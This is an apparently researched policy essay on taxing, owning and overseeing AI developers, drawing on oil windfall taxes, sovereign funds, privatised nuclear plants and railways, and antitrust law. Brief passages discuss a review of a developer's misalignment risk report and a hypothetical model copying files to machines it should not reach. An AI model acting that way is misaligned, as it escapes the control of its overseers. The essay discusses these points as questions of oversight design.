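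By June 2024 these measures had raised €26.2 billion, and governments expected the total to reach €28.7 billion, according to the European Commission's *Report on Chapter III of Council Regulation (EU) No 2022/1854* (2025). That was more than the Commission's original estimate of €25 billion, but small compared with the cost of energy support, which was about €340 billion over the same two years. Most governments used at least some of the money to help customers with their bills, especially vulnerable households.

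Poland, Italy and the Netherlands collected 72% of the money, while France collected only €67 million. France probably collected so little because it taxed only profits earned there, and its largest oil company, TotalEnergies, earns most of its profits elsewhere. An AI tax would have the same problem if developers could choose which country to report their profits in.

Britain's Energy Profits Levy began in May 2022 at 25% of North Sea profits, on top of existing taxes, and was due to end in 2025. Governments have since raised the rate to 35% and then 38%, and extended the levy three times, to March 2030, according to *Oil and gas revenues* (2025) by the Office for Budget Responsibility, Britain's official forecaster. The Treasury minister Dan Tomlinson told Parliament that the levy had raised more than £11 billion by December 2025 (*Offshore Industry*, 2025).

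All North Sea taxes together raised £19.6 billion over three years, while the government spent £44 billion protecting consumers from high energy prices, according to the Grantham Research Institute's *Institute responds to potential premature removal of energy profits levy*.

The levy's yield has been almost as hard to predict as that of the 1980 tax. In March 2026 the OBR expected it to raise £2.5 billion over the following five years. By October, after a war in the Middle East had pushed up oil and gas prices, the OBR expected £9 billion (*Economic and fiscal outlook*, 2026). Higher prices raise profits and also keep the levy in force for longer, because it ends early if prices stay low enough for six months.

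At first the levy rewarded investment generously. *Government revenues from oil and gas production September 2025* (2025), published by Britain's tax authority, HMRC, lists the allowances. For every £100 invested, a company could deduct £180 from the profits subject to the levy. That saved it £45, while the levy took £25 of each £100 of profit it made later. The government cut the extra allowance in 2023 and abolished most of it in November 2024. An oil company planning a field that would take years to build had little idea what the levy would be when production began.

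A permanent replacement for the UK's windfall tax should be easier to predict. HMRC (2026) has published a draft law for a 35% tax on revenue above oil and gas price thresholds that rise with inflation. The oil threshold is $90 a barrel, according to S&P Global's *UK eyes price mechanism to succeed oil, gas 'windfall tax' by 2030* (2025), so a company selling at $100 would owe $3.50 a barrel. The design is much like the American tax of 1980, so it will probably raise nothing in most years and a lot in a few.

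### Why Norway's 78% tax doesn't stop investment

Britain's levy and its other two taxes on North Sea profits now total 78%, the rate Norway has charged since 1992. Norway's is a rent tax, which is meant to take only the profit beyond what a company needs to make an investment worthwhile. To do this, it lets companies deduct their costs in full and, for most of the tax, refunds them when they make a loss.

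Suppose a field costs 100 to develop and later earns 150. In a simple version of the tax, the state covers 78 of the cost and the company pays 22. The state then takes 117 of the earnings, which leaves the company 33. The company has made 50% on its money, the same as with no tax. If the field turns out empty, the company loses 22 instead of 100. If the state taxed revenue at 78% without sharing the cost, a company would spend 100 to get back 33, so none would drill.

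Norway's system isn't quite this neutral, because companies have to spread some deductions over several years. But it is close enough that companies have kept investing there despite a tax rate that would otherwise look ruinous.

A tax like this would be awkward to apply to AI developers today. At Norway's full rate, the government would owe Anthropic about $440 million for its operating loss in the third quarter of 2026. The state would help pay for training runs in the hope of large profits later. As in the contest model, a tax that shares costs as well as gains also leaves companies' incentive to race unchanged.

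### What Norway's fund controls

The tax is one of three main sources of money for Norway's Government Pension Fund Global, along with the state's direct stakes in oil and gas fields and its dividends from Equinor, an oil company that is about two-thirds state-owned. The government can spend roughly 3% of the fund's value each year, which is the return it expects after inflation. The fund held about $2 trillion at the end of 2025, more than half of it from investment returns.

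The fund invests only outside Norway, and it can't hold more than 10% of the voting shares in a listed company. On average it owns about 1.5% of each listed company worldwide. It votes at their annual meetings, publishes its votes, and can sell its shares on ethical grounds. In November 2025 it voted against a Tesla pay package worth up to $1 trillion for Elon Musk, but shareholders approved it with more than 75% of the votes cast.

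Norway controls its oil industry through licences, safety regulators and its shares in Equinor. Its oil fund exists to spread the income from one risky product across the world economy. Sanders's proposed fund would instead concentrate risk, because it would hold half of every large AI company and little else. It could reduce that risk by selling AI shares and buying others, but it would then lose votes in the AI companies.

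### What Alaska's dividend did to work

Alaska has paid a dividend from a public fund for longer than anywhere else. Its Permanent Fund has saved part of the state's oil income since 1976 and is now worth $91 billion (Schena, 2026, *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers*). Since 1982 it has paid an equal dividend to nearly every resident each year. The dividend was $3,284 in 2022, $1,000 in 2025 and $1,200 in 2026. It varies partly because the state also uses the fund to pay for its budget.

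In *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (2022), Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu asked whether the dividend had led people to work less. Nearly everyone in Alaska gets it, so they couldn't compare Alaskans who did with Alaskans who didn't. Instead they built a "synthetic" Alaska, a weighted mix of other states whose employment and population had resembled Alaska's before 1982, and compared it with the real one over the following decades.

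The share of Alaskans with a job was about the same as in the synthetic Alaska, but the share working part-time was 1.8 percentage points higher, an increase of 17%. Jones and Marinescu suggest that some people cut their hours or left work, but that local spending of the dividends created jobs for others. As this explanation predicts, employment did better in businesses that sell to local customers, such as shops and restaurants, than in those that sell mostly outside the state.

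The result is reassuring about a payment of about $1,000, roughly what the sponsors of Sanders's bill suggest, but it is much weaker evidence about a payment large enough to live on. The study also had only a few years of data from before the dividend for matching Alaska with other states, and Alaska's economy depends heavily on the price of oil. A national dividend may not produce the same extra local spending, because Alaska's dividend comes largely from oil and from investments elsewhere, whereas a fund that owned half of America's AI companies would take much of its money from other Americans.

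### Can AI companies leave?

An oil company can leave Norway, but its fields stay, and another company will pump the oil under the same tax. AI companies can move much more of what makes them valuable, because model weights are files and researchers can relocate. Data centres are the hardest part to move, since they take years to build and need huge amounts of electricity.

The U.S. Senate bill has detailed rules against AI companies moving abroad to avoid tax. American tax law can already treat a foreign company that buys an American one as American, but only if the American company's old shareholders hold at least 80% of the merged company. The bill would lower that threshold to more than 50% for AI companies. If a British company bought an American AI developer and the developer's old shareholders ended up with 60%, the merged company would count as American. Even if they held only 40%,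 it would count as American if its senior managers worked mainly in the United States and at least a quarter of its staff, pay, assets or income was there.

The bill makes an exception for companies with substantial business in their new country. Under the regulations it refers to, a company would need about a quarter of its staff, pay, assets and income there to qualify. A developer with a large research office and several data centres in Britain might meet that test, although the bill lets the Treasury raise the threshold. The developer's American subsidiaries would probably still have to hand over half of their shares.

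These rules should stop a company from moving only on paper. They would not stop its best researchers from resigning and starting a new company in London or Abu Dhabi, since that would not count as a move. Read literally, the bill would tax the new company too, because it applies to "any corporation or partnership" in the AI business and doesn't require the business to be American. But an American law can't make a company in Abu Dhabi issue shares to the US Treasury.

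One advantage of the share levy over an annual profits tax is that the Treasury would still own half of a company that left after paying the levy, whereas a company can escape future profits taxes by leaving. The main risk is that companies would leave before the levy starts, since they would have the months of debate in Congress and another 90 days after the bill became law to decide.

### Can a tax find the winner?

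AI companies can also lose their lead, and many have lost money for years. Under the EU's formula, a developer that made losses throughout the comparison period would have no normal profit to measure against, so almost all the profit from its first good year would count as surplus, even if it only made up for earlier losses. Britain's levy has a similar flaw because companies can't use old losses to reduce it.

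Letting companies use old losses causes a different problem. Britain's other North Sea taxes do allow it, and the OBR reports that companies with large unused losses have been merging with profitable ones. It expects mergers already completed to cost the government £1.3 billion by 2032, and allows another £0.8 billion for future ones. An AI tax with the same rule would make a failed lab more attractive to Google or Microsoft, which could use the lab's losses to reduce the tax on their own profits. American law limits buying companies for their losses, but a tax meant to counter concentrated power shouldn't encourage it at all.

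Owning shares avoids having to work out who has made a windfall. A fund that owned half of every American AI developer would profit whichever of them won, without anyone having to define a normal year's profits. It would not profit if a Chinese developer won. It might also receive little income because, as Schena points out, AI companies need a lot of cash themselves.

### Did any of this weaken the companies?

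No study seems to have measured whether these taxes reduced the political influence of the companies that paid them. The European Commission's review, for example, reports how much governments raised and how they spent it. The limited evidence comes from what happened to the taxes themselves, and it is mixed.

The American oil industry kept a good deal of influence after the windfall profit tax became law in 1980. In 1981, Congress cut the rate on newly discovered oil and exempted independent producers' smallest wells. Lower rates encouraged drilling, so these changes are not clear evidence of lobbying. The industry did not get the whole tax repealed until the tax had stopped raising money.

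Oil and gas companies in Britain have had less success in opposing their windfall tax. Bloomberg's *UK Keeps Oil and Gas Windfall Tax in Blow to Industry* (2025) reported that the government, three years after the levy began, decided to keep it until 2030 despite complaints that it was hurting investment and jobs. That decision may reflect the state of public finances more than any weakness in the industry. The companies got a milder permanent replacement, but they also objected to that.

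Norway is the hardest case for the view that taxing an industry will curb its power. In 2020, after 28 years of a 78% tax, Norwegian oil companies and unions campaigned for help during the pandemic, and parliament gave the companies more generous tax relief than the government had proposed. A state that depends on an industry for revenue has its own reasons to favor that industry, and voters would have similar reasons if every American received a dividend from AI companies.

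## Evidence on safety oversight

A government that depends on an industry's money may oversee it less strictly, and a firm that no longer has a rich parent company may spend less on safety. The AI industry is too new for anyone to have measured either effect in it, but researchers have studied both in older industries, where regulators have counted accidents and violations for decades.

### Nuclear reactors under new owners

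When American utilities sold nuclear reactors to independent producers around 2001, some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to raise profits. The sold reactors also ran for more of the year, so any neglect would have coincided with heavier use. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compares changes in safety at the sold reactors with changes at those the utilities kept, allowing for differences in size and technology.

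The sold reactors did better on every measure, with fewer fires, fewer sudden power changes caused by malfunctions, fewer serious enforcement actions from regulators and less radiation exposure for workers. The size of the improvement is uncertain because such events are rare.

Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, repeated the analysis of emergency shutdowns after correcting what they considered errors in data and method. The improvement became much smaller, and without 2008 and 2009 they could not distinguish it from zero. Hausman (2019) replied to their criticisms in *Comment*. They disagree about whether the sales made reactors safer, but neither side found that the sales made reactors more dangerous.

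Hausman thinks the new owners were careful because a safety incident could close a reactor for months, and they could no longer pass the loss on to customers. This incentive works only if a regulator can close an unsafe plant, and she warns that the result might not hold under weaker rules. The incentive might also be weak at a plant near the end of its life, whose owner has few future profits to protect. Counts of fires or shutdowns don't directly measure the risk of a meltdown.

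### British railways after the split

Britain changed much more at once. From April 1994 the government divided British Rail, which had run both tracks and trains, into about 100 organisations and privatised them. One company, Railtrack, owned the tracks and signals, while others ran the trains.

British Rail's accident rates had been falling for 27 years before the split. *Rail safety and rail privatisation in Britain* (Evans, 2007) projected those trends forward and compared them with what happened afterwards, up to 2003. The figures below come from the OECD's *Safety and Regulatory Reform of Railways* (2010), which Evans also wrote.

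| Great Britain, from 1994 to 2003 | Expected from the earlier trend | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal train collisions, derailments and overruns | 10.8 | 9 |
| Deaths in those accidents | 39.6 | 59 |
| Fatal accidents to individuals, such as people struck by trains (excluding trespassers) | 319 | 209 |
| Fatal collisions between trains and road vehicles | 43.5 | 28 |
| Other significant train accidents, mostly non-fatal | 1,146 | 915 |

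Only the falls in accidents to individuals and in significant train accidents are too large to be due to chance. Deaths in train collisions and derailments were higher than expected because 31 people died in a single collision at Ladbroke Grove in 1999. Without that collision, the total would have been 28. Evans sees no reason to attribute the crash's severity to privatisation.

The comparison assumes that accidents under British Rail would have kept falling at the same rate, which nobody can check. It also can't separate the effect of the split from the effect of private ownership. Governments also generally spent much more on safety regulation when they restructured their railways. Japan's experience helps a little, because it privatised its railway in 1987 but mostly kept tracks and trains together. *The economics of railway safety* (Evans, 2013) reports 331 train accidents there over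 the next 20 years, against an expected 452. Safety improved with and without separation, so separation probably didn't cause the improvement, though it didn't prevent it.

The longer British record is also reassuring. Different organisations have mostly continued to run the tracks and the trains. Evans (2020) found in *Fatal Train Accidents on Britain's Main Line Railways* that 2019 was the twelfth year in a row without a fatal train collision, derailment or overrun.

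### The broken rail at Hatfield

These averages include the Hatfield accident of 17 October 2000, which critics of the split still cite. A rail broke under an express train north of London, killing four people and injuring 70. Railtrack owned the rail, and a contractor, Balfour Beatty, maintained it.

Railtrack already knew the rail was cracked. According to an essay from the Evatt Foundation, an Australian research group, it had scheduled the replacement for what turned out to be a month after the crash, and would probably have replaced the rail much sooner if it and the engineers had agreed on a time during the busy summer. The head of the company running the train blamed incompetence "somewhere between Railtrack and the contractor". In 2005 both Railtrack and the contractor were convicted of breaking safety law.

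The OECD report lists this kind of failure among the risks of restructuring. Duties that one organisation used to handle may become unclear once several share them, and important warnings may get lost between companies. The Health and Safety Commission's *Recommendations by the Hatfield Investigation Board* (2002) accordingly covered how companies managed safety and maintenance, as well as the design and inspection of track.

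However, the failure at Hatfield occurred at the boundary between the track owner and its contractor, and an integrated railway can hire contractors too. Britain's later record suggests that companies can learn to manage such boundaries. Hatfield is better evidence that a separation law has to specify who is responsible for what than that separation is dangerous.

All this evidence is thin. Egan and colleagues (2007), whose review the OECD report summarises, started with 13,532 studies that might have shown how privatisation affected health and safety in rich countries, and found only 11 they could use.

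### When one part of government polices another

*When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) is the closest large study to the case of a public AI fund, in which a government would regulate what it owns. It covers about 3,100 power plants and 1,000 hospitals under the American Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and about 4,300 water utilities under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013. Public and private facilities of each type do the same work under the same rules.

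Public power plants and hospitals were about 9% more likely than private ones to break air pollution rules in a given year, and about 20% more likely to have a high-priority violation. Public water utilities had 14% more health violations and 29% more violations of testing and reporting rules. These estimates control for the size or type of facility, local incomes and differences among states. When Konisky and Teodoro included every large source of air pollution, from incinerators to smelters, the difference in air violations was no longer statistically significant, which they attribute to how little those facilities have in common.

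The evidence on punishment is weaker. Public power plants and hospitals that broke the rules were about 20% less likely to be fined than private ones. They were also 1% less likely to receive any sanction, and public water utilities were 3% less likely to face formal action, but either of these last two differences could be due to chance.

Konisky and Teodoro explain the pattern by costs. A private company can often pass compliance costs on to its customers, while a public manager has to persuade politicians to raise taxes or water bills. A fine on a public body falls on the same public that the regulator serves, and a regulator can hardly threaten to close a city's only water supply. Public bodies also have political allies. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost a series of court and administrative cases over the environmental effects of its Tellico Dam, then won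 an exemption from Congress.

Konisky cautions in Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015) against treating this compliance gap as a simple case for privatisation, which can also reduce accountability.

### What half-ownership would change

Only part of this explanation applies to a fund like the one in Senator Sanders's bill. An AI company would still raise money from investors and customers, so it wouldn't need a vote in Congress to pay for more safety testing. It would also have competitors, unlike most water utilities.

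Fines would work less well, though. If a regulator fined a company $1 billion, the government would be paying half of it to itself through the fund. To have the same effect on private shareholders as before, the fine would have to be $2 billion.

The fund would also make strict rules more expensive for voters. Suppose a safety order took $100 billion off the value of one company. The fund would lose $50 billion, and if it paid out 5% of its value each year, each American would get about $7 less a year. Few people would object to that. But if a rule for the whole industry cut the value of a $7 trillion fund by a fifth, each person would lose about $200 a year. The broadest safety rules, which seem the most useful in the racing models, would therefore meet the most resistance.

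In the fund's favour, its representatives on company boards would have to promote public safety and could learn about a problem before any regulator. Putting the fund in the Treasury would keep it separate from the Commerce Department, which has recently done the most to restrict AI models.

The voluntary stakes that the White House has discussed might lack even that protection. Howard Lutnick's Commerce Department could end up arranging the government's stake in a company whose products it can order off the market.

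### Stopping a model

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice, although a June executive order disclaimed any licensing requirement.

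The June order is good evidence that a concentrated industry is easy to stop. The department had to deal with only one company, which kept its models' weights private and could switch off access. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once thousands of people have downloaded it.

However, vertical integration had little to do with why the order worked. Anthropic rents nearly all of its compute, so it is one of the less integrated leading developers. The order worked because few companies build models this strong and because Anthropic had not published the weights. Splitting Google's cloud business from Gemini would change neither. A horizontal breakup, or a separation that made entry much easier, would give regulators more developers to watch.

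The order also resembles the shutdowns that Hausman thinks made nuclear operators careful. Anthropic's revenue was about $125 million a day in the spring of 2026, based on figures Fortune reported, so losing its best models for 19 days could have been very expensive even if most customers switched to older ones. But a reactor's owner knows roughly what will get the reactor closed. Developers that can't tell what would trigger an export-control order have a reason to stay on good terms with the administration and a weaker reason to improve their safety work.

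### Seeing inside a developer

Stopping a model is useful only if somebody knows when to do it, and developers hold much of the relevant evidence. In October 2026, METR, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, examined part of that evidence in its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, the risk of its models causing a catastrophe by pursuing goals it didn't intend was low.

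METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

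Anyone who read only the public version would therefore have been too optimistic. Still, Anthropic let METR see the examples, and a more secretive developer would have received less criticism. Researchers who study transport accidents have the same problem. The OECD report quotes the economist Rune Elvik's warning that a high number of reported incidents may reflect strong concern for safety.

Neither separation nor a tax would give outsiders a right to this evidence. As a separate company, Gemini could be as secretive as Google is now. The fund's board members could see more, but a bad report might damage companies that the fund half owns. Jayapal's federal inspectors would have access without that conflict of interest, which is a good reason to keep inspection separate from both ownership policies.

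### Cloud companies as a check

Separation might still provide some independent information, because a cloud company that rents chips to AI developers knows who its customers are, how many chips they use and for how long. It can also turn the chips off. It usually can't see what a customer is training, since customers keep their data and code private. It could therefore catch a developer that lied about the size of a training run, but not one that lied about how its model behaved.

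Google now trains Gemini on its own chips in its own data centres, so no outside company is in a position to notice safety problems. A law that split Google's AI development from its computing business would put the separate computing company in that position.

Ownership also affects whether a cloud company would report a problem at an AI developer. Suppose it owns 14% of a developer worth $1.75 trillion, close to Google's position in Anthropic, and rents the developer $10 billion of compute a year. It then finds a problem that would lead a regulator to halt the developer's training for three months. The halt could cost the cloud company up to $2.5 billion in rent and, if it cut the developer's value by a tenth, another $24.5 billion on its stake. Separation would remove only the loss on the stake, so an independent cloud company would still be reluctant to report its best customers and would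 need a legal duty to do so.

The power to cut off customers for safety reasons is also easy to abuse. The OECD report warns that established train companies might call newcomers unsafe to protect their own markets. A cloud company that sells its own models would be tempted to do the same to rival developers, and safety would sound like a better excuse than limited capacity. A cloud company that doesn't sell models would have no rival product to protect, so its warnings would be easier to believe. This is probably the best safety argument for separating cloud companies from model developers.

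A developer could still avoid full scrutiny by dividing its work among several cloud providers, each of which would see only part of it, unless they all reported to the same regulator. A rich developer could use Ramzanali's exemption for private clouds to avoid outside scrutiny altogether by building its own data centres. The companies with the strongest models are the most likely to be able to afford this.

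Hatfield exposed the last weakness. Suppose a model running on rented servers starts copying files to machines it shouldn't be able to reach. The developer's staff can see the model's actions, and the cloud company's staff can see unusual network traffic. Each might assume the other is dealing with it. An integrated company can make the same mistake between two departments, but one chief executive can order both to act. A separation law could reduce the danger by naming one company as responsible for stopping the model and requiring the other to pass on warnings within a fixed time.

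Open-weight models need a different point of oversight. One is Hugging Face, a website where developers download many of these models and which could refuse to host a dangerous one. NVIDIA has agreed to buy it for $12.93 billion, and Bologa (2026), in *AI Antitrust*, reports that the US Justice Department is asking whether the deal could tie developers to NVIDIA's chips. The deal also raises a safety question, because NVIDIA would earn money whenever customers bought its chips to run a dangerous model.

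### The request for permission to slow down

These checks all depend on someone outside the developers, whereas the slowdown that Dario Amodei called for in September 2026 would depend on the developers themselves, and he wanted antitrust permission for rivals to coordinate it. AI companies have since asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust liability, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The administration called the request "moat-digging", meaning that the companies wanted to protect themselves from competition.

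FTC chair Andrew Ferguson had already hinted at that answer. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) quotes him as saying that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that ask for an exemption while lobbying for new regulations. He was speaking for himself and didn't name Anthropic. Less than a week later, a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of already agreeing to slow down, at the expense of their paying subscribers (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

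Suspicion of a joint slowdown is reasonable, because it could raise the companies' profits even if it made nobody safer, and a cynical agreement would look much the same from outside as a sincere one. In the earlier contest for a prize worth 100, two companies each spend 25 and expect to gain 25. If they agreed to spend only 10 each, each would expect to gain 40.

The best open-weight models are only about three months behind, so a pause of that length by the leaders alone could erase their lead. The agreement to slow down would protect the leaders only if something also held back their followers, such as a licence that newcomers found hard to get. Ferguson's objection to combining an exemption with new regulations is therefore stronger than an objection to the exemption alone.

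### Is an exemption necessary?

Antitrust law leaves competitors considerable room to share test methods or warn each other about dangerous behaviour. An agreement to delay products is much harder to defend, because it limits what customers can buy. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered an engineering society's rule against competitive bidding, which the society defended by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court held that competitors can't justify such a rule by arguing that competition itself is dangerous. AI developers would be making a similar argument if they defended an agreement to delay products on safety grounds.

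The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collects contributors' views on whether existing law is enough or agencies should give clearer guidance. Evan Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* argues that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests, and that the existing routes offer different degrees of protection and oversight.

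Companies can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would sue, but a favourable answer doesn't stop private plaintiffs like those in the September case from suing. The Defense Production Act gives companies a defence against antitrust claims if they act under a voluntary agreement that the government has approved for national defence. Officials are involved in that process from the start, which should make it harder to disguise a cartel as a safety plan.

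Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. They propose their own structure for safety talks to use until Washington provides real leadership. Whatever the companies' motives, an exemption broad enough to cover any "slowdown" would be a mistake. A narrow one could specify the models and tests it covers, expire after a few months, and require the companies to give their records to a regulator.

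### How each policy would affect a slowdown

Separating cloud companies from model developers wouldn't change how many developers had to agree to a slowdown, at least at first. It would make cheating on the agreement easier to catch, because independent cloud companies could count the chips each developer was using. But a cloud company with no models of its own would earn more when developers race, because they rent more chips, so it would have every reason to lobby against a pause. Google, which now both rents out chips and develops models, has interests on both sides.

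A profits tax would give the government a share of any profits from collusion. In the contest example, the agreement raises the two companies' combined gain from 50 to 80, and a 50% tax on net profit would collect 15 of the extra 30. Small voluntary stakes would have a similar but weaker effect. An administration that now calls the exemption "moat-digging" might be more tolerant of it once the government owned part of the companies.

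If Congress added the safety exception that Sanders's bill lacks, a public fund that owned half of every developer could vote for a pause without any agreement between the companies. A commission with a public duty would then decide when to slow down, whereas the exemption the companies want would leave that decision to them. The commission would still have to accept lower payouts for the public if it chose to slow down.

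A law that required approval before release, as Jayapal proposes, would make an exemption unnecessary, because companies aren't making an agreement when they obey the same rule. Such a law would also bind newcomers, who would find it hardest to wait for approval. Limiting it to models trained with computing power above a high threshold would spare most of them, though the threshold would have to change as training became more efficient.

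## How long each approach has lasted

A safety law, a separation or a public fund can restrain AI companies only while later governments keep it in force. Four famous American separations lasted between 12 and 72 years before Congress or a court ended them. Public funds have been harder to abolish, but politicians have often used the money for other purposes.

### Why a promise to share later may not hold

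The theoretical case against sharing gains afterwards is that whoever holds power when the payments are due may not make them. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, asked why European elites gave poor people the vote in the nineteenth century when they could have kept power and paid them instead. In their model, the elite pays only when it fears a revolution. The poor know the payments will stop once the danger passes, so they put little value on a promise of future payments.

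Suppose a revolution would leave each poor person $30 a year better off, and the elite can transfer at most $50 a year to each of them before people move their work out of the taxed economy. The elite pay only in years when a revolution is possible. If that is four years out of five, the poor can expect about $40 a year, and they accept the payments. If it is one year out of five, they can expect about $10, so they revolt at the first chance. The elite can prevent this by giving them the vote, because a majority of poor voters can then collect the $50 every year.

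Britain extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884, and taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to almost 19% in 1927. The First World War probably explains part of that rise, and Acemoglu and Robinson accept that changing values and rivalry within the elite also helped to spread the vote. Their central claim is about commitment. Acemoglu and Robinson (2006) argued that political institutions determine who will hold power in the future as well as who benefits today. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) discussed the commitment problem when it awarded them and Simon Johnson the economics prize.

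Elections frequently threaten leaders' hold on power in a democracy, so a tax on AI companies should be fairly secure as long as voters keep their leverage. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues that they may lose it. Governments and companies look after ordinary people because people do useful work, pay taxes and can remove their rulers. If AI did most of the work, the first two reasons would weaken, and better surveillance could weaken the third. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) adds that a state funded by AI profits would depend less on its citizens and more on the AI systems. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) treats the collapse of democratic institutions as a tail risk, an unlikely but extreme outcome.

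OpenAI has already changed one promise of this kind. From 2019 it capped what investors could earn and promised anything above the cap to its nonprofit parent. In 2025 it removed the cap and instead gave the nonprofit about a quarter of the shares. The nonprofit may gain more from the shares, but OpenAI dropped the promise about extreme profits before it had made any.

Huang and Manning argue in *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth* that governments should act before the wealth concentrates, because by the time a country needs large-scale redistribution, the owners of AI may be able to avoid paying for it. They point to the GI Bill of 1944, which gave American veterans the means to earn more through education, home loans and business loans. For AI, they suggest training, cheap access to computing power and a national fund that owns shares in AI companies.

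Vogel and Malhotra support this priority with some evidence from a study by Blanchet, Chancel and Gethin. It found that the United States gave a larger share of national income to its poorer citizens through taxes and benefits than any of 26 European countries did. Inequality still grew much faster in the United States between 1980 and 2017, because pre-tax incomes diverged more there. The study couldn't establish whether schools, labour law or financial rules caused the difference, and it didn't test separation.

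Huang and Manning don't propose separation either. Their argument supports an early equity levy at least as well as it supports separation, since both would take effect before AI companies became too powerful to resist. They even accept that a basic income could count as predistribution if it came early enough for people to invest it in skills and technology.

Acting early also doesn't remove the need to enforce a policy later. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026), which builds on Acemoglu and Robinson's model, argues that redistribution stays at a given level only while political work keeps it there. Separation needs the same work, because a regulator has to keep refusing mergers and exceptions. Education is different, since no later government can take back a degree. Shares fall in between, because a later government can sell them but can't easily pretend they never existed.

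A weak commitment may be little better than none. *The Political Coase Theorem* reports a laboratory experiment in which people reached better joint outcomes when they could bind themselves to a deal, but only large increases in their ability to do so made much difference.

### Voters who defend their payments

Supporters of redistribution reply that payments create voters who will fight to keep them. The New Deal offers a rough comparison because Congress passed the Social Security pension law and separation laws for banks and electricity companies within about two years of each other. Vogel and Malhotra write that later presidents expanded Social Security while Congress let the New Deal's market rules "drift", leaving them unchanged as companies found ways around them. Social Security still exists, but both separation laws are gone. Hardly anyone notices when a regulator reinterprets a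 banking rule, so such rules are easier to weaken than pensions, where people immediately see a smaller cheque.

Oil-rich countries show that governments don't automatically share wealth with their citizens. *The Intelligence Curse* cites research by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog on Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which had similar oil income per person and long-serving autocrats. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality was still 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that oil-rich rulers pay for welfare when they fear for their survival, which is close to Acemoglu and Robinson's model. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses such states to argue for taxing AI before governments lose interest in their citizens, but its claim that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty goes too far.

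Political scientists disagree about whether oil money weakens democracy. Ross (2015), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, found strong evidence that it helps autocracies survive. From 1960 to 2008, no autocracy with more oil and gas income per person than Mexico became a lasting democracy. Some studies find that oil makes countries that were already democratic more stable, some find no effect, and others suggest that it helps rich democracies with strong institutions and harms weaker ones.

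In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo compared countries with their own pasts, using data going back to 1800, and found no sign that oil held back democracy. Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reran the analysis and concluded that Haber and Menaldo were right about the period before the 1970s. But after 1980, countries without much oil became democratic at more than twice the rate of oil producers. Andersen and Ross think the reason is that foreign companies had kept most of the oil profits until governments nationalised the industry in the 1970s.

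Others still doubt the result. Bergougui and Murshed (2020) studied 100 developing countries and found an apparent curse when they ignored the institutions each country already had. Brooks and Kurtz (2022), in *Oil “Rents” and Political Development*, object that most studies measure oil sales although the theory is about profits, and they consider the question unresolved.

Andersen and Ross's explanation, if correct, raises a concern about a public AI fund, which would also move profits from companies to a government. But their finding concerns autocracies, and the United States would start as a democracy. *The Intelligence Curse* treats Norway as an exception for a similar reason. Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905, and it had honest and capable officials long before it found oil. The experience of oil states is therefore a poor guide to whether a fund would weaken an established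 democracy, but it does suggest setting the fund's rules while voters can still enforce them.

### What became of the separation laws

The Banking Act of 1933, usually called Glass-Steagall, barred ordinary banks from underwriting most securities, that is, from selling new shares and bonds on behalf of companies. It also barred them from sharing an owner with a firm "engaged principally" in that business. J.P. Morgan remained a bank, and several of its partners left to found Morgan Stanley.

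The rule held for about half a century. In 1987 the Federal Reserve decided that a bank's sister company wasn't "principally" engaged in underwriting if it earned no more than 5% of its revenue that way. It raised the limit to 10% in 1989 and 25% in 1996. In 1998 the bank Citicorp merged with Travelers, which owned an insurer and a large securities firm. The law gave the new company, Citigroup, at least two years to sell whatever it couldn't legally keep. Congress repealed the ban on common ownership in November 1999, before the time ran out.

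Part of Glass-Steagall survives. A bank still can't deal in most securities itself, so its parent company has to do that work through a separate subsidiary. In effect, Congress replaced structural separation with a form of functional separation.

The Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935 regulated companies that owned other companies, often several layers deep. By 1932, eight such groups controlled almost three-quarters of the private electricity business. The act allowed each group to keep only a connected system that regulators could supervise, and in 1946 the Supreme Court upheld the power to break up the rest. The number of registered holding companies fell from 216 in 1938 to 18 in 1958.

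That success made the law harder to defend. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which enforced it, recommended repeal in the early 1980s because it thought the original problem was gone. Congress exempted some independent power producers in 1978 and more in 1992, then repealed the act in 2005. Berkshire Hathaway completed its purchase of the utility PacifiCorp weeks after the repeal took effect. Many utilities have merged since, but nobody has rebuilt the holding-company pyramids of the 1920s.

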